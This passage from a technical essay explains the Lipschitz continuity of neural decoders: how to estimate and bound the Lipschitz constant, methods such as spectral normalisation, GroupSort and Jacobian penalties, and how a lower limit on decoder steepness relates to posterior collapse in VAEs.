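# Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Decoders and the Smoothness and Stability of Latent Representations

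## Decoders, latent codes and the Lipschitz constant

A neural decoder is a network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a larger object such as an image, a sound or a three-dimensional shape. Its Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change as the code changes. If the constant is 5, the output never moves more than five times as far as the code does. Most systems that generate images, sound and video now end with a decoder. Researchers disagree about whether and how to control its Lipschitz constant.

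### Models that contain a decoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder E compresses a data point x, such as a photograph, into a code z = E(x), and the decoder D maps that code back to an approximation of x. Training adjusts both networks to bring the reconstruction close to the original, for example by minimizing the squared error over the pixels. Image autoencoders usually add two more losses, which the essay *Generative modelling in latent space* describes. A perceptual loss compares features that another, fixed network extracts from the two images, and an adversarial loss uses a further network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real pictures. None of these losses specifies what the decoder should output for a code that no training image produced.

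A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the single code with a probability distribution. For each x the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the decoder receives a random draw z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and the multiplication goes coordinate by coordinate. The designer also fixes a prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian, as the distribution that codes should follow overall. Training maximises an objective that Camuto and Willetts (2022), in *Variational Autoencoders*, write for one data point as

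ELBO(x) = E_{q(z|x)}[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

Here q(z|x) is the posterior, the encoder's distribution of codes for x, and p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to x given z. If the decoder's output carries Gaussian noise of fixed size, the reconstruction term amounts to a negative squared error between x and D(z), averaged over the random draws of z. The KL term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior departs from the prior and is zero when the two agree. Training balances accurate reconstruction from noisy codes against this penalty. If the penalty dominates, the model can suffer posterior collapse, in which the codes carry almost no information about the data. To make new data, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it.

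Other models have no encoder. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the decoder, called a generator, receives random codes from the start of training and learns to fool a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated data from real data. Liu, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization*, assigned the codes by hand, giving 0 to a torus and 1 to a double torus. They then trained one network, called a neural field, to output the signed distance from any point in space to the surface for any code.

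Large image generators combine these parts in two stages. Engineers train an autoencoder, freeze it, and then train a second model, now usually a diffusion or autoregressive one, to produce new codes. The decoder turns those codes into pictures, so its inputs come from the second model instead of an encoder and include any errors that model makes.

### Why nearby codes should give similar outputs

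A designer who edits a shape by changing its latent code needs small changes in the code to deform the shape slightly, not replace one chair with a different one. Smoothness also matters when someone searches for a code. Liu and colleagues trained networks to morph from a circle at code 0 to a star at code 1. They then sampled points from the star's outline and, starting from 0.5, adjusted the code step by step to fit them. The search found the star with a smooth decoder but got stuck in a poor local minimum with an ordinary one.

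The same property is desirable wherever codes are inexact. A VAE adds noise to its codes during training, and a two-stage generator decodes imperfect codes during generation. Someone who blends two images by averaging their codes also relies on the decoder to produce reasonable outputs for codes between the two.

### From continuity to the Lipschitz condition

A decoder is continuous at z if, for any output tolerance, however small, there is some distance the code can move from z without changing the output by more than that tolerance. The definition doesn't limit how small that distance can be, so a continuous decoder can be arbitrarily steep. For example, tanh(kz) is continuous for every k, but with k = 1,000 it rises from −0.995 to 0.995 as z moves from −0.003 to 0.003. The square root is also continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but its slope grows without limit near 0.

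Trained networks do behave like this. Liu and colleagues fitted a neural field to a cat at code 0 and a circle at code 1, and penalised its slope at codes 1/3 and 2/3. Although neural fields are continuous by construction, the trained network was flat at those two codes and concentrated the change in shape between codes 0 and 1/3.

Lipschitz continuity supplies the missing ceiling. A decoder is Lipschitz if some number L satisfies

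‖D(z) − D(z′)‖ ≤ L ‖z − z′‖ for all codes z and z′,

and the smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. The bars denote ordinary Euclidean length here, although some papers measure distance in other ways. Sharp corners are allowed: the absolute value |z| has constant 1 and a kink at zero.

The Lipschitz constant also depends on the scale of the latent space. If every code is multiplied by ten and the decoder first divides its input by ten, the reconstructions stay the same but the constant is ten times smaller. The constants of two decoders are therefore comparable only if their codes have similar spread, which a fixed prior helps to ensure.

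### Steepness at a point, and over a region

The Jacobian J(z) is the matrix of the decoder's partial derivatives at z. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with code coordinate j, so a small step v in the code moves the output by roughly J(z)v. The largest singular value of J(z) is the greatest length J(z)v can have when v has length 1, which is the decoder's steepness at z in its most sensitive direction.

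The Lipschitz constant on a convex region, one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points, is the largest value that this steepness reaches (strictly, the supremum, since the decoder may only approach it). The proof has two halves. For the upper half, walk from z′ to z in a straight line and add up the changes on the way:

D(z) − D(z′) = ∫₀¹ J(z′ + t(z − z′)) (z − z′) dt.

If the steepness never exceeds S, the right-hand side has length at most S‖z − z′‖ for every pair of codes, so L ≤ S. Conversely, for a small step from any point in its most sensitive direction, the ratio of output change to code change approaches the steepness there as the step shrinks, so L cannot be smaller than the steepness at any point. ReLU networks lack a derivative at some points because their activation, max(0, z), has a corner. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep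 neural networks*, use Rademacher's theorem to show that these points have zero total volume and that the formula holds over the rest.

If a set of codes is not convex, a decoder's Lipschitz constant on it can be much larger than its steepness at any point in the set. Suppose the codes occupy a thin C-shaped band, a circle of radius 1 with a small piece missing, and the decoder outputs the angle travelled along the C. Its steepness is about 1 everywhere on the band. The two tips are perhaps 0.1 apart, but their outputs differ by about 6.2, so the Lipschitz constant on the band is about 60. Measuring steepness only where the data's codes lie can therefore miss large differences in output between nearby codes.

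The global constant covers the whole latent space. A local constant, as Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) define it in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, is the smallest L that satisfies the Lipschitz condition for all pairs of codes within a chosen region. The function z² has constant 2 between −1 and 1, constant 20 between −10 and 10, and no global constant. The distinction matters for decoders that contain dot-product self-attention, the core operation of transformers, because that operation is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs but generally not over all inputs, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026).

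### The product bound

Plain networks with standard activations always have a finite global constant. Take a layer that computes ρ(Wu + b), where W is a weight matrix, b a bias and ρ an activation that acts on each coordinate separately. Between two inputs u and u′ the bias cancels, and

‖W(u − u′)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖u − u′‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. The activation then stretches distances by at most its own steepest slope. Luo and colleagues list these slopes: 1 for ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid (earlier papers had given 1), about 1.1 for Swish and about 1.13 for GELU. When one function feeds another, the second stretches what the first has already stretched, so their constants multiply. For K layers,

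L ≤ s₁‖W₁‖ × s₂‖W₂‖ × … × s_K‖W_K‖,

with s_k the steepest slope of the k-th activation. A residual block, which adds its input to the output of a branch, has a constant of at most 1 plus that of the branch. Ten such blocks with branches of constant 1 already give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The bound is easy to compute and often far too high. A decoder with one code coordinate and two hidden neurons shows why:

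D(z) = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

Only the left neuron is active for positive z and only the right one for negative z, so the sum equals |z| and the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer's matrix is the column (1, −1) and the output layer's is the row (1, 1), each with norm √2. Since ReLU contributes a factor of 1, the product bound is √2 × √2 = 2.

The missing factor of two comes from misalignment between the layers. The first layer always sends its signal along (1, −1), but the output layer responds most strongly to signals along the perpendicular direction, (1, 1). ReLU can switch off one neuron, which turns the signal only part of the way toward (1, 1). Scaman and Virmaux point out that the product bound is exact only if the activation at every layer maps the most stretched direction of one matrix onto the most sensitive direction of the next.

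In deep networks these losses multiply. On a two-dimensional toy problem, where a grid search can approximate the true constant, Scaman and Virmaux found a product bound of 33 for a four-layer network whose true constant was about 6.6, and a bound of 19,248 for a ten-layer network whose true constant was about 17. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collect reports of overestimates ranging from a factor of 100 to more than 10²⁰. They attribute part of the overestimate to "dead" neurons, which no input activates but whose weights still count toward the bound, and part to biases, which the bound ignores. They show that changing only the biases can move the true constant of a small network from zero to the order of its width without changing the bound.

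### Why exact constants are hard to compute, and what tighter estimators do

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, each with its own Jacobian. Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP. Sampling codes and recording the largest Jacobian norm gives only a lower bound, and even a search for the maximum can miss it. For the ten-layer toy network, simulated annealing, a randomised search, reached only 5.8, although the grid search had found 17.

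LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, gives upper bounds that take account of the activations. It uses the fact that ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. In the example above, let two codes differ by δ. The inputs to the two neurons then differ by δ and −δ; call the differences in their outputs a and b. The slope limits mean that a(δ − a) ≥ 0 and b(−δ − b) ≥ 0, and algebra gives

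δ² − (a + b)² = (δ − a + b)² + 2a(δ − a) + 2b(−δ − b).

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so |a + b| ≤ |δ|. Since a + b is the change in the decoder's output, this proves a Lipschitz bound of 1, which is the decoder's true constant. LipSDP searches for such proofs automatically. It attaches a nonnegative weight to each neuron's slope inequality and uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, to find the weights that prove the smallest bound.

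LipSDP's running time rises quickly with network size. With one weight per neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues needed about 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 neurons and about 12 minutes for one of 3,000. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP's bounds as the least conservative available with polynomial-time guarantees, but finds the whole family of methods much less scalable than multiplying norms. A newer method, ECLipsE, splits the large problem into a chain of small ones, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) finds ECLipsE's bounds nearly equal to LipSDP's. Xu and Sivaranjani's local version computes a bound over a ball of inputs, and as the ball shrinks, this bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the centre.

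Kuang and colleagues still defend the crude product bound. For a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, they obtained 26.78 from the product and 17.88 from ECLipsE, which took nearly five minutes. Rescaling the neurons before multiplying lowered the product to 21.94 in half a minute. They also argue that looseness matters less in training, where the optimiser can shape the network to suit the bound. Using the product bound and an activation built from sines and cosines, they trained autoencoders that could not expand distances under a norm learned in training. These autoencoders had lower reconstruction error than the competing Lipschitz methods at every code length they tried.

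Image decoders are usually much larger than the networks in these tests. A published "Lipschitz constant" for an image decoder may be an upper bound from layer norms or a lower bound from sampled Jacobians, and the two can differ by orders of magnitude.

### Smoothness in the code and smoothness in the weights

A decoder's output depends on its weights as well as on its code. The Lipschitz constant at issue here holds the weights fixed and moves the code. Sensitivity to the weights is a separate matter, which bears on how training proceeds, and a network can be gentle in one respect and violent in the other. The function |z| also equals

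0.01 × ReLU(100z) + ReLU(−z).

The decoder is still the same function of the code, so its Lipschitz constant is still 1. But raising the weight 0.01 by 0.01 now doubles the output for every positive z, whereas the same change to the corresponding weight in the original version changes the output by one per cent. The product bound depends only on the weights, and it rises from 2 to about 100. Kuang and colleagues prove that any ReLU network has an equivalent form whose product bound is arbitrarily large. A large product of norms is therefore only weak evidence that a decoder is steep in its code, although a small product does prove that it isn't.

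### Four views on controlling the constant

- Some researchers want a ceiling on the decoder's steepness, so that small changes or errors in the code cannot cause large changes in the output.
- Others want a floor as well, because a decoder that ignores its code altogether satisfies any ceiling.
- A third group holds that data in separate groups needs a decoder that is steep somewhere, since a gentle one fed from a single connected cloud of codes will fill the gaps with outputs that resemble no real data.
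- On the remaining view one number for the whole decoder is too coarse, and the thing to measure is how sensitivity varies from place to place and direction to direction, for which the Jacobian supplies a ruler called the pullback metric.

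## The case for limiting how steep the decoder is

The argument for a ceiling on the decoder's Lipschitz constant starts from the fact that codes are rarely exact. If a code z picks up an error e, the definition of the Lipschitz constant gives

‖D(z + e) − D(z)‖ ≤ L‖e‖.

An output tolerance t therefore allows any latent error up to t/L. With L = 8 and t = 2, a latent error of length 0.25 keeps the output within tolerance at every code and in every direction. A larger error may also keep it within tolerance, but the inequality does not guarantee this.

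These lengths are measured across all coordinates together. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of 64 code coordinates has a typical length of 8σ, so a limit of 0.25 corresponds to a σ of about 0.03. In the output, a 64×64 colour image has 12,288 values, so a distance of 2 could mean a change of 0.018 in every value or a jump from 0 to 1 in four of them.

If an engineer knows only that the errors have mean squared length s², the mean squared output error is at most L²s². By Markov's inequality, the chance that the output error exceeds t is then at most L²s²/t². For s = 0.1 and the same L and t, that chance is at most 16%. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) build their guarantees in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* on the same two steps.

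### Bounds that hold at every code

A cheaper precaution would be to measure the decoder's slope at the training codes and penalise it there. Suppose that two training codes, 0 and 1, should decode to the outputs 0 and 1. The decoder

D(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(100(z − ½))

fits both almost perfectly. Its slope is practically zero at the two codes but 50 at z = ½. The straight line D(z) = z has slope 1 everywhere, so the penalty favours the steep decoder over the gentle one. Liu and colleagues' network behaved in much the same way when it moved most of its change in shape away from the codes where they had penalised the slope.

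In a two-stage generator, the decoder receives codes that no training image produced, so errors can occur where nobody measured the decoder's slope. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) note in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that networks are often easy to train with Jacobian penalties, but that these penalties do not provably enforce a Lipschitz constraint.

A global bound also makes testing more informative. In a two-dimensional latent space, a grid with spacing 0.1 over the square from −3 to 3 has 3,721 codes, and every code in the square is within 0.071 of one of them. With L = 8, testing every grid code ensures that any untested output from the square is within 0.57 of a tested one. The size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so this works for a shape editor with two or three sliders but not for an image model with hundreds of coordinates.

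Because the Lipschitz constants of successive networks multiply, an engineer can also divide an overall error budget between the encoder and decoder and set each one's limit before training.

### Spectral normalisation

Methods that guarantee a bound usually rely on the product formula. If every weight matrix and every activation has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the whole decoder does too. Multiplying the output of each of the K weight matrices by M^(1/K) changes this bound to M. For a three-layer decoder with M = 8, the factor is 2 per layer.

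Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues devised in 2018 for GAN discriminators, divides each weight matrix W by an estimate of its largest singular value. Power iteration computes this estimate by starting from a random vector v, rescaling Wv to length 1, then multiplying the result by Wᵀ and rescaling again to get a new v. Each round turns v further toward the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv approaches the largest singular value. Weights change only slightly between training updates, so one round per update, starting from the previous v, usually keeps the estimate close.

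Since v has length 1, the length of Wv can never exceed the true norm of W. Dividing W by this length can therefore leave a matrix with a norm slightly above 1, so a strict guarantee requires computing the norms accurately after training. The method takes little enough computation to use on large models. In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) list BigGAN and SAGAN, two image GANs, among the models that apply it to both the generator and the discriminator.

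Spectral normalisation reduces the decoder's expressive power. The decoder ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which equals |z|, has two weight matrices of norm √2. Spectral normalisation divides each by √2 and leaves |z|/2. The certificate then gives a bound of 1, but the decoder's true Lipschitz constant has fallen from 1 to ½, and its outputs span half their original range for the same inputs.

### GroupSort and orthonormal layers

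Anil and colleagues proved that no other choice of weights would repair this. Their theorem covers networks with a single output, weight matrices of norm at most 1, and activations, such as ReLU or tanh, that act on each neuron separately, never decrease and have slope at most 1. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear, so no network of this kind can represent |z|.

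No layer can lengthen the gradient as it travels backwards through the network, so it can arrive with length 1 only if no layer shortens it. A ReLU blocks the gradient at every inactive neuron. Every neuron that affects the output must therefore stay active, and a ReLU that is always active passes its input through unchanged. In experiments by Anil and colleagues, ReLU networks under a norm constraint kept most of their activations positive and became less nonlinear as a result.

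Their alternative activation, GroupSort, splits a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges values, so the gradient keeps its length, and sorting two vectors never moves them further apart. Suppose that the groups have two members and the larger value goes first, the order that *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) uses. A decoder can then produce |z| in three steps:

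1. The first matrix sends z to (z/√2, −z/√2).
2. Sorting gives (|z|/√2, −|z|/√2).
3. The output row (1/√2, −1/√2) combines these into |z|.

Both matrices have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is also the true constant.

The activation alone does not prevent losses, because a matrix whose largest singular value is 1 can still shrink signals in other directions. Anil and colleagues therefore set all the singular values to 1 with a procedure called Björck orthonormalisation. In its simplest form, each step replaces W with

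W(3I − WᵀW)/2,

which changes every singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. The steps converge for any starting value between 0 and √3, so a preliminary rescaling of the matrix is enough to make them work. They are also differentiable, and training can run them inside every forward pass. Anil and colleagues used two or three steps per pass and 15 or more at the end of training, since 15 each time would be too slow for wide layers. Decoding costs nothing extra afterwards, because one can store the finished matrices.

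If no layer of the decoder narrows, this construction sets the decoder's exact steepness, not just an upper bound. Each orthonormal matrix then preserves lengths and GroupSort only permutes, so the decoder multiplies the length of a small step in any direction by exactly M, apart from the effect of a final output activation. The designer therefore cannot make the decoder gentle in some places and steep in others. Distant codes can still produce the same output, because sorting folds the space, as when z and −z both give |z|.

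Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with norm constraints can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) gives a similar theorem for a family of residual networks with d inputs and a hidden width of only d + 3. But a decoder has many outputs, and approximating each of its m outputs with a separate 1-Lipschitz network can give a combined Lipschitz constant as large as √m, which is about 111 for a 64×64 colour image. These theorems therefore do not establish that a bounded network can approximate every equally bounded image decoder.

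### Penalties on the Jacobian

A penalty adds a term to the training loss and leaves the architecture unchanged. For example, *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2019) penalizes the squared size of the decoder's Jacobian at the training codes. The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F, whose square is the sum of the squared entries and also the sum of the squared singular values. This sum is at least the square of the decoder's steepness at a given code, so a small value shows that the decoder is gentle there in every direction.

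Two decoder Jacobians can have the same Frobenius norm penalty but differ in their maximum steepness. With 64 code coordinates, a Jacobian with one singular value of 8 and 63 zeros has a Frobenius norm of 8, and so does one whose singular values all equal 1. The first is eight times as steep in its steepest direction.

Computing the whole Jacobian is slow, because a decoder from 128 coordinates to a 64×64 colour image has about 1.6 million partial derivatives at each code. A random projection avoids most of that work. If y is an image of independent standard Gaussian noise, then Jᵀy is the gradient of the scalar y·D(z), which takes one backward pass to compute, and the expected value of ‖Jᵀy‖² over draws of y is exactly ‖J‖_F². Each update is still slower, because training has to differentiate through this gradient.

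StyleGAN2, the image generator that Karras and colleagues published in 2020, uses the same projection in its path-length penalty:

(‖J(w)ᵀy‖ − a)², averaged over codes w and noise images y.

Here a is a running average of the lengths ‖J(w)ᵀy‖ seen so far. The penalty pushes lengths below a up and lengths above it down. If the length is the same everywhere, the penalty is zero however large that length is, so it evens out the generator's sensitivity without limiting how large it can be. The penalty also applies to w, an intermediate code that a separate network computes from the original Gaussian draw, so it does not limit how steep that network can be.

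### Noise on the code as a hidden penalty

VAE training discourages steepness without any explicit term for it. Let μ be the mean code for a data point x, and let training add noise σε, where ε is standard Gaussian. For small σ, a Taylor expansion gives

D(μ + σε) ≈ D(μ) + σJε + ½σ²q(ε).

J is the Jacobian at μ, and q(ε) describes the decoder's curvature. The i-th entry of q(ε) is εᵀHᵢε, where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of output i. The reconstruction error without noise is r = D(μ) − x. Subtracting x, squaring and averaging over ε gives the expected squared error.

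- The product of r with σJε averages to zero, because ε does.
- The average of ‖Jε‖² is ‖J‖_F², because the coordinates of ε are independent and have variance 1.
- The product of r with the curvature leaves σ² r·c, where cᵢ is the trace of Hᵢ.

Together these give

E‖D(μ + σε) − x‖² ≈ ‖r‖² + σ²‖J‖_F² + σ² r·c,

with an error of order σ⁴. The middle term is a Jacobian penalty with weight σ². For D(z) = 3z and σ = 0.1, it adds 0.09 to the expected squared error, and in this linear case the formula is exact.

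Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive the middle term in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, but treat all curvature effects as order σ⁴. That is correct only if the reconstruction is perfect or the curvature term c is zero. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, keep the curvature in their derivation and note that it disappears for ReLU decoders, which are piecewise linear. Even for these decoders, curvature can be ignored only if the noise is small enough that it rarely moves a code from one linear region to another.

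In most VAEs the encoder learns σ, so training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the noise. The KL term resists this. Kumar and Poole worked out the balance for a β-VAE, in which a factor β multiplies the KL term, with a standard Gaussian prior and Gaussian outputs. The best posterior covariance is approximately

Σ = (I + JᵀJ/β)⁻¹.

In a direction where the decoder has singular value s, the noise variance is thus β/(β + s²), which is smaller where the decoder is steeper. Putting this covariance back into the objective produces a loss with no noise in it:

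½‖x − D(μ)‖² + (β/2)‖μ‖² + (β/2) Σᵢ log(1 + sᵢ²/β).

The final term sums contributions from all the singular values sᵢ of J. When they are all well below √β, the term is close to ½‖J‖_F². Above √β, it grows only logarithmically. With β = 1, increasing one singular value from 0 to 1 raises the term by 0.35, but increasing it from 10 to 11 raises the term by only 0.09. With noise fixed at σ = 1, the same two increases would add 0.5 and 10.5. A VAE that learns its noise therefore only weakly penalizes making an already steep decoder steeper.

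Kumar and Poole tested how closely the noise-free loss matches that of a β-VAE. On 5,000 held-out images of handwritten digits, the two losses were close over a wide range of β, though the gap grew with β. They also trained autoencoders on an approximation of the noise-free loss that samples a single column of the Jacobian at each step. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, their FID scores were close to those of β-VAEs, and in both kinds of model a large β made the generated faces blurrier. These results are good evidence that the hidden penalty accounts for much of the noise's effect, but Kumar and Poole did not measure Lipschitz constants.

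Camuto and Willetts did, using noise of fixed size. Their theory does not require the noise to be small. For one code coordinate and a smooth decoder with one output, they express the variance that the noise causes in the output as

Var = Σₖ (σ²ᵏ/k!) (average k-th derivative)², for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Larger noise puts disproportionately more weight on the decoder's higher derivatives, which are large when the output has fine ripples. The reconstruction error includes the output variance caused by this noise, so minimising the error should favour smoother decoders as σ grows.

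To check how noise affects the Lipschitz constant, they trained small fully connected VAEs at three noise levels and bounded the decoders' constants with a layer-by-layer version of LipSDP. As σ rose from its smallest value to 1, the average bound fell from 17.9 to 2.2 for a one-dimensional curve, from 137,000 to 75,000 for CelebA, and from 2,730 to 1,790 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

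The trend matches the theory, but these numbers would make weak guarantees for images. With a bound of 75,000, an output tolerance of 2 allows a latent error of less than 0.00003. The true constants may be much lower, since LipSDP gives upper bounds. The theory is also incomplete. Camuto and Willetts use a Poincaré inequality, Var ≤ L²σ², which implies that L is at least the output's standard deviation divided by σ. Reducing the variance lowers this bound but need not lower L, and they acknowledge that they cannot certify a maximum. Heavy noise also damaged reconstructions. In a convolutional VAE trained on CelebA, the faces lost fine detail and looked more alike as σ grew.

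Many current image generators have little of this protection. Li and colleagues observe that the tokenizers of latent diffusion models typically use a KL weight of around 10⁻⁶ to keep reconstructions sharp, so the encoder learns to add almost no noise. Their Variance Expansion loss rewards the encoder for keeping some noise.

### Replacing the noise with explicit regularisation

If noise helps mainly by smoothing the decoder, a designer could smooth the decoder directly and drop the noise. Ghosh and colleagues took this step. They began with a VAE whose noise has the same fixed size for every data point, removed the noise, and obtained an ordinary autoencoder with the loss

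‖x − D(z)‖² + (β/2)‖z‖² + λR, where z = E(x).

The regulariser R can be the squared Jacobian norm at the training codes or the sum of the squared decoder weights. Spectral normalisation has also been tried. Penalising the squared weights, known as weight decay, limits the product bound indirectly, because if the squared entries of K weight matrices add up to S, the product of the matrices' norms is at most (S/K)^(K/2).

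Training without noise avoids the random draws that make a VAE's gradients erratic. It also no longer ties the codes to a prior, so there is no ready-made distribution to draw new codes from. Ghosh and colleagues fit a distribution to the training codes afterwards. They argue that VAEs need this step too, because a VAE's codes seldom match the prior, and codes drawn from the prior can fall where the decoder was not trained.

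The regularised autoencoders generated images and molecules as good as or better than those of VAEs, so a usable latent space does not require random noise. The result is weaker evidence that a less steep decoder helps, because fitting a distribution to the latent codes after training also greatly improved the samples of ordinary VAEs. The baselines included autoencoders with no explicit regulariser, because techniques such as batch normalisation might already smooth a network enough.

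### Guarantees and costs compared

| Method | What it controls | Where the control applies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Largest singular value of each layer | Every code, if the norms are accurate | True constant can fall well below the bound |
| Orthonormal layers with GroupSort | All singular values of each layer | Every code | Extra matrix products in training; an unusual activation |
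| Jacobian penalty | Sum of squared singular values | Sampled codes, on average | Slower updates; a weight to tune |
| Path-length penalty | Unevenness of sensitivity | Sampled codes, on average | Slower updates; no ceiling |
| Fixed latent noise | Approximately σ²‖J‖_F² | Around the training codes | Blurred reconstructions |
| Learned latent noise | Roughly the logarithm of large singular values | Around the training codes | Little effect when β is small |

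A strict bound reduces reconstruction quality. Barrett and colleagues built VAEs from orthonormal layers and GroupSort, with ten code coordinates and the same Lipschitz limit M on encoder and decoder. M was useful between about 5 and 10. Lower limits spoiled the reconstructions, and higher ones made the VAEs no more robust than an ordinary VAE. Their decoders ended in a sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4, so the decoders' actual Lipschitz constants were at most M/4, or 1.25 to 2.5 over that range. The loss of quality depends partly on the method, since Kuang and colleagues' more recent autoencoders reconstructed better than other Lipschitz-constrained ones.

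A limit L on the decoder's Lipschitz constant also affects where the encoder places its codes. If two images are 20 apart and L = 8, a decoder can reproduce both only if their codes are at least 2.5 apart. Barrett and colleagues found that the codes of their constrained VAEs spread far beyond the prior. They attribute this to the need to keep different images distinguishable. Samples from the prior therefore often landed far from any training code.

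Spreading out the codes can cancel the benefit of limiting L. If L falls only because the codes have spread out, and the errors in generated codes grow in proportion, the errors in the output stay the same. A limit on L is therefore useful only if the scale of the codes is also limited. Barrett and colleagues reduced the spread by giving the KL term more weight, and the term (β/2)‖z‖² has the same effect in Ghosh and colleagues' autoencoders.

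## The case for a lower limit as well

A decoder that outputs the same grey image for every code has a Lipschitz constant of 0. It meets every ceiling, and no error in the code can damage its output, but the code carries no information. Some researchers therefore want a floor too, a positive number m such that

‖D(z) − D(z′)‖ ≥ m ‖z − z′‖ for all codes z and z′.

With a lower limit, different codes always give different outputs, a property called injectivity. The limit is stricter than injectivity because it also sets a minimum distance between the outputs, relative to the distance between the codes. The decoder D(z) = 0.001z is injective, but it turns codes that are 1 apart into outputs that are 0.001 apart.

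Nearly constant decoders are a practical risk. The VAE objective implicitly penalizes the decoder's Jacobian, so training keeps the decoder steep along a latent direction only if the better reconstruction outweighs the penalty.

### Posterior collapse in a linear decoder

Take a single code coordinate with a standard normal prior, and let the decoder D(z) = wz have Gaussian output noise of variance 1. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, exp(−z²/2) × exp(−(x − wz)²/2). Completing the square gives a normal distribution with

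mean wx/(1 + w²) and variance 1/(1 + w²).

Averaged over the data that this model generates, the KL divergence from prior to posterior is ½ log(1 + w²).

| w | Posterior variance | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.15 |

All three decoders satisfy an upper limit of 3 on the Lipschitz constant. With w = 3, observing x removes 90% of the uncertainty about the code. With w = 0.1, it removes only 1%, so the posterior is almost the same as the prior.

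The lower limit on the decoder's slope depends on the output noise. If the noise has variance σ², then w²/σ² replaces w² in these formulas, so a slope of 0.1 is ample when σ = 0.01. Like the upper limit, the lower limit also depends on the scale of the codes.

Training can end in complete collapse even when the optimiser works correctly. Suppose the data have mean zero and variance v, and the noise variance is fixed at 1. The model predicts a variance of 1 + w², so the best fit has w² = v − 1 if v is above 1. If v is 1 or less, the noise accounts for all the spread in the data, and the best w is 0.

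### Why collapse is a property of the model

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2021), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved a general result of this kind. They call the code non-identifiable if p(x|z), the probability of the data given the code, is the same for every z. Their theorem is that the posterior equals the prior exactly when the code is non-identifiable. The proof needs only Bayes' rule,

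p(z|x) = p(z) × p(x|z)/p(x).

If p(x|z) does not depend on z, the fraction p(x|z)/p(x) equals 1 and the posterior equals the prior. Conversely, if the posterior and prior agree everywhere, the fraction is 1 for every z, so p(x|z) is constant in z. This argument does not depend on neural networks or an approximate encoder.

*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* gives an example in which a good fit to the data does not prevent posterior collapse. The data form two well-separated clusters, and the model has a two-valued label followed by a fully flexible decoder. One optimal fit gives each cluster its own label. Another gives both labels the same distribution, which the decoder transforms into the two clusters. Both fits have the same likelihood, so maximum-likelihood training does not favor the informative one. The paper's supplement adds a linear case, in which a model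 with two code coordinates is fitted to 500 points that vary along only one. An optimal solution leaves one coordinate unused, and that coordinate's posterior equals its prior.

The theorem concerns the exact posterior. An encoder that is too simple can collapse even when the exact posterior does not, and changing the decoder does not fix this.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the decoder should be injective, and built VAEs meant to guarantee it. They measured the share of active units, which are code coordinates whose average value varies noticeably between data points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the share rose from 0.1 in an ordinary VAE to 1.0, and the fit to held-out images improved. On questions and answers from Yahoo, it rose from 0 to 0.8 with almost no change in fit. But injectivity rules out only exact collapse. For example, the linear decoder with w = 0.1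 is injective, but its code is still nearly useless.

A conditional GAN, which turns one image into another with the help of a random code, also often produces the same output whatever the code is. Ramasinghe, Farazi and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking conditional GAN training*, note that earlier remedies make the outputs more varied by raising the ratio of output change to code change. Without an upper limit on this ratio, however, the output can jump abruptly as the code moves. They instead trained an existing model, Pix2Pix, to keep the ratio between a lower and an upper limit. Its outputs became more varied and more realistic with the same network architecture.

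### A floor with a guarantee

The quantitative version for VAEs comes from Kinoshita, Oono and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network*. "Inverse Lipschitz" is their name for a decoder with a floor m. They measure the gap between prior and posterior by the relative Fisher information divergence,

F = ∫ ‖∇ log p(z) − ∇ log p(z|x)‖² p(z) dz,

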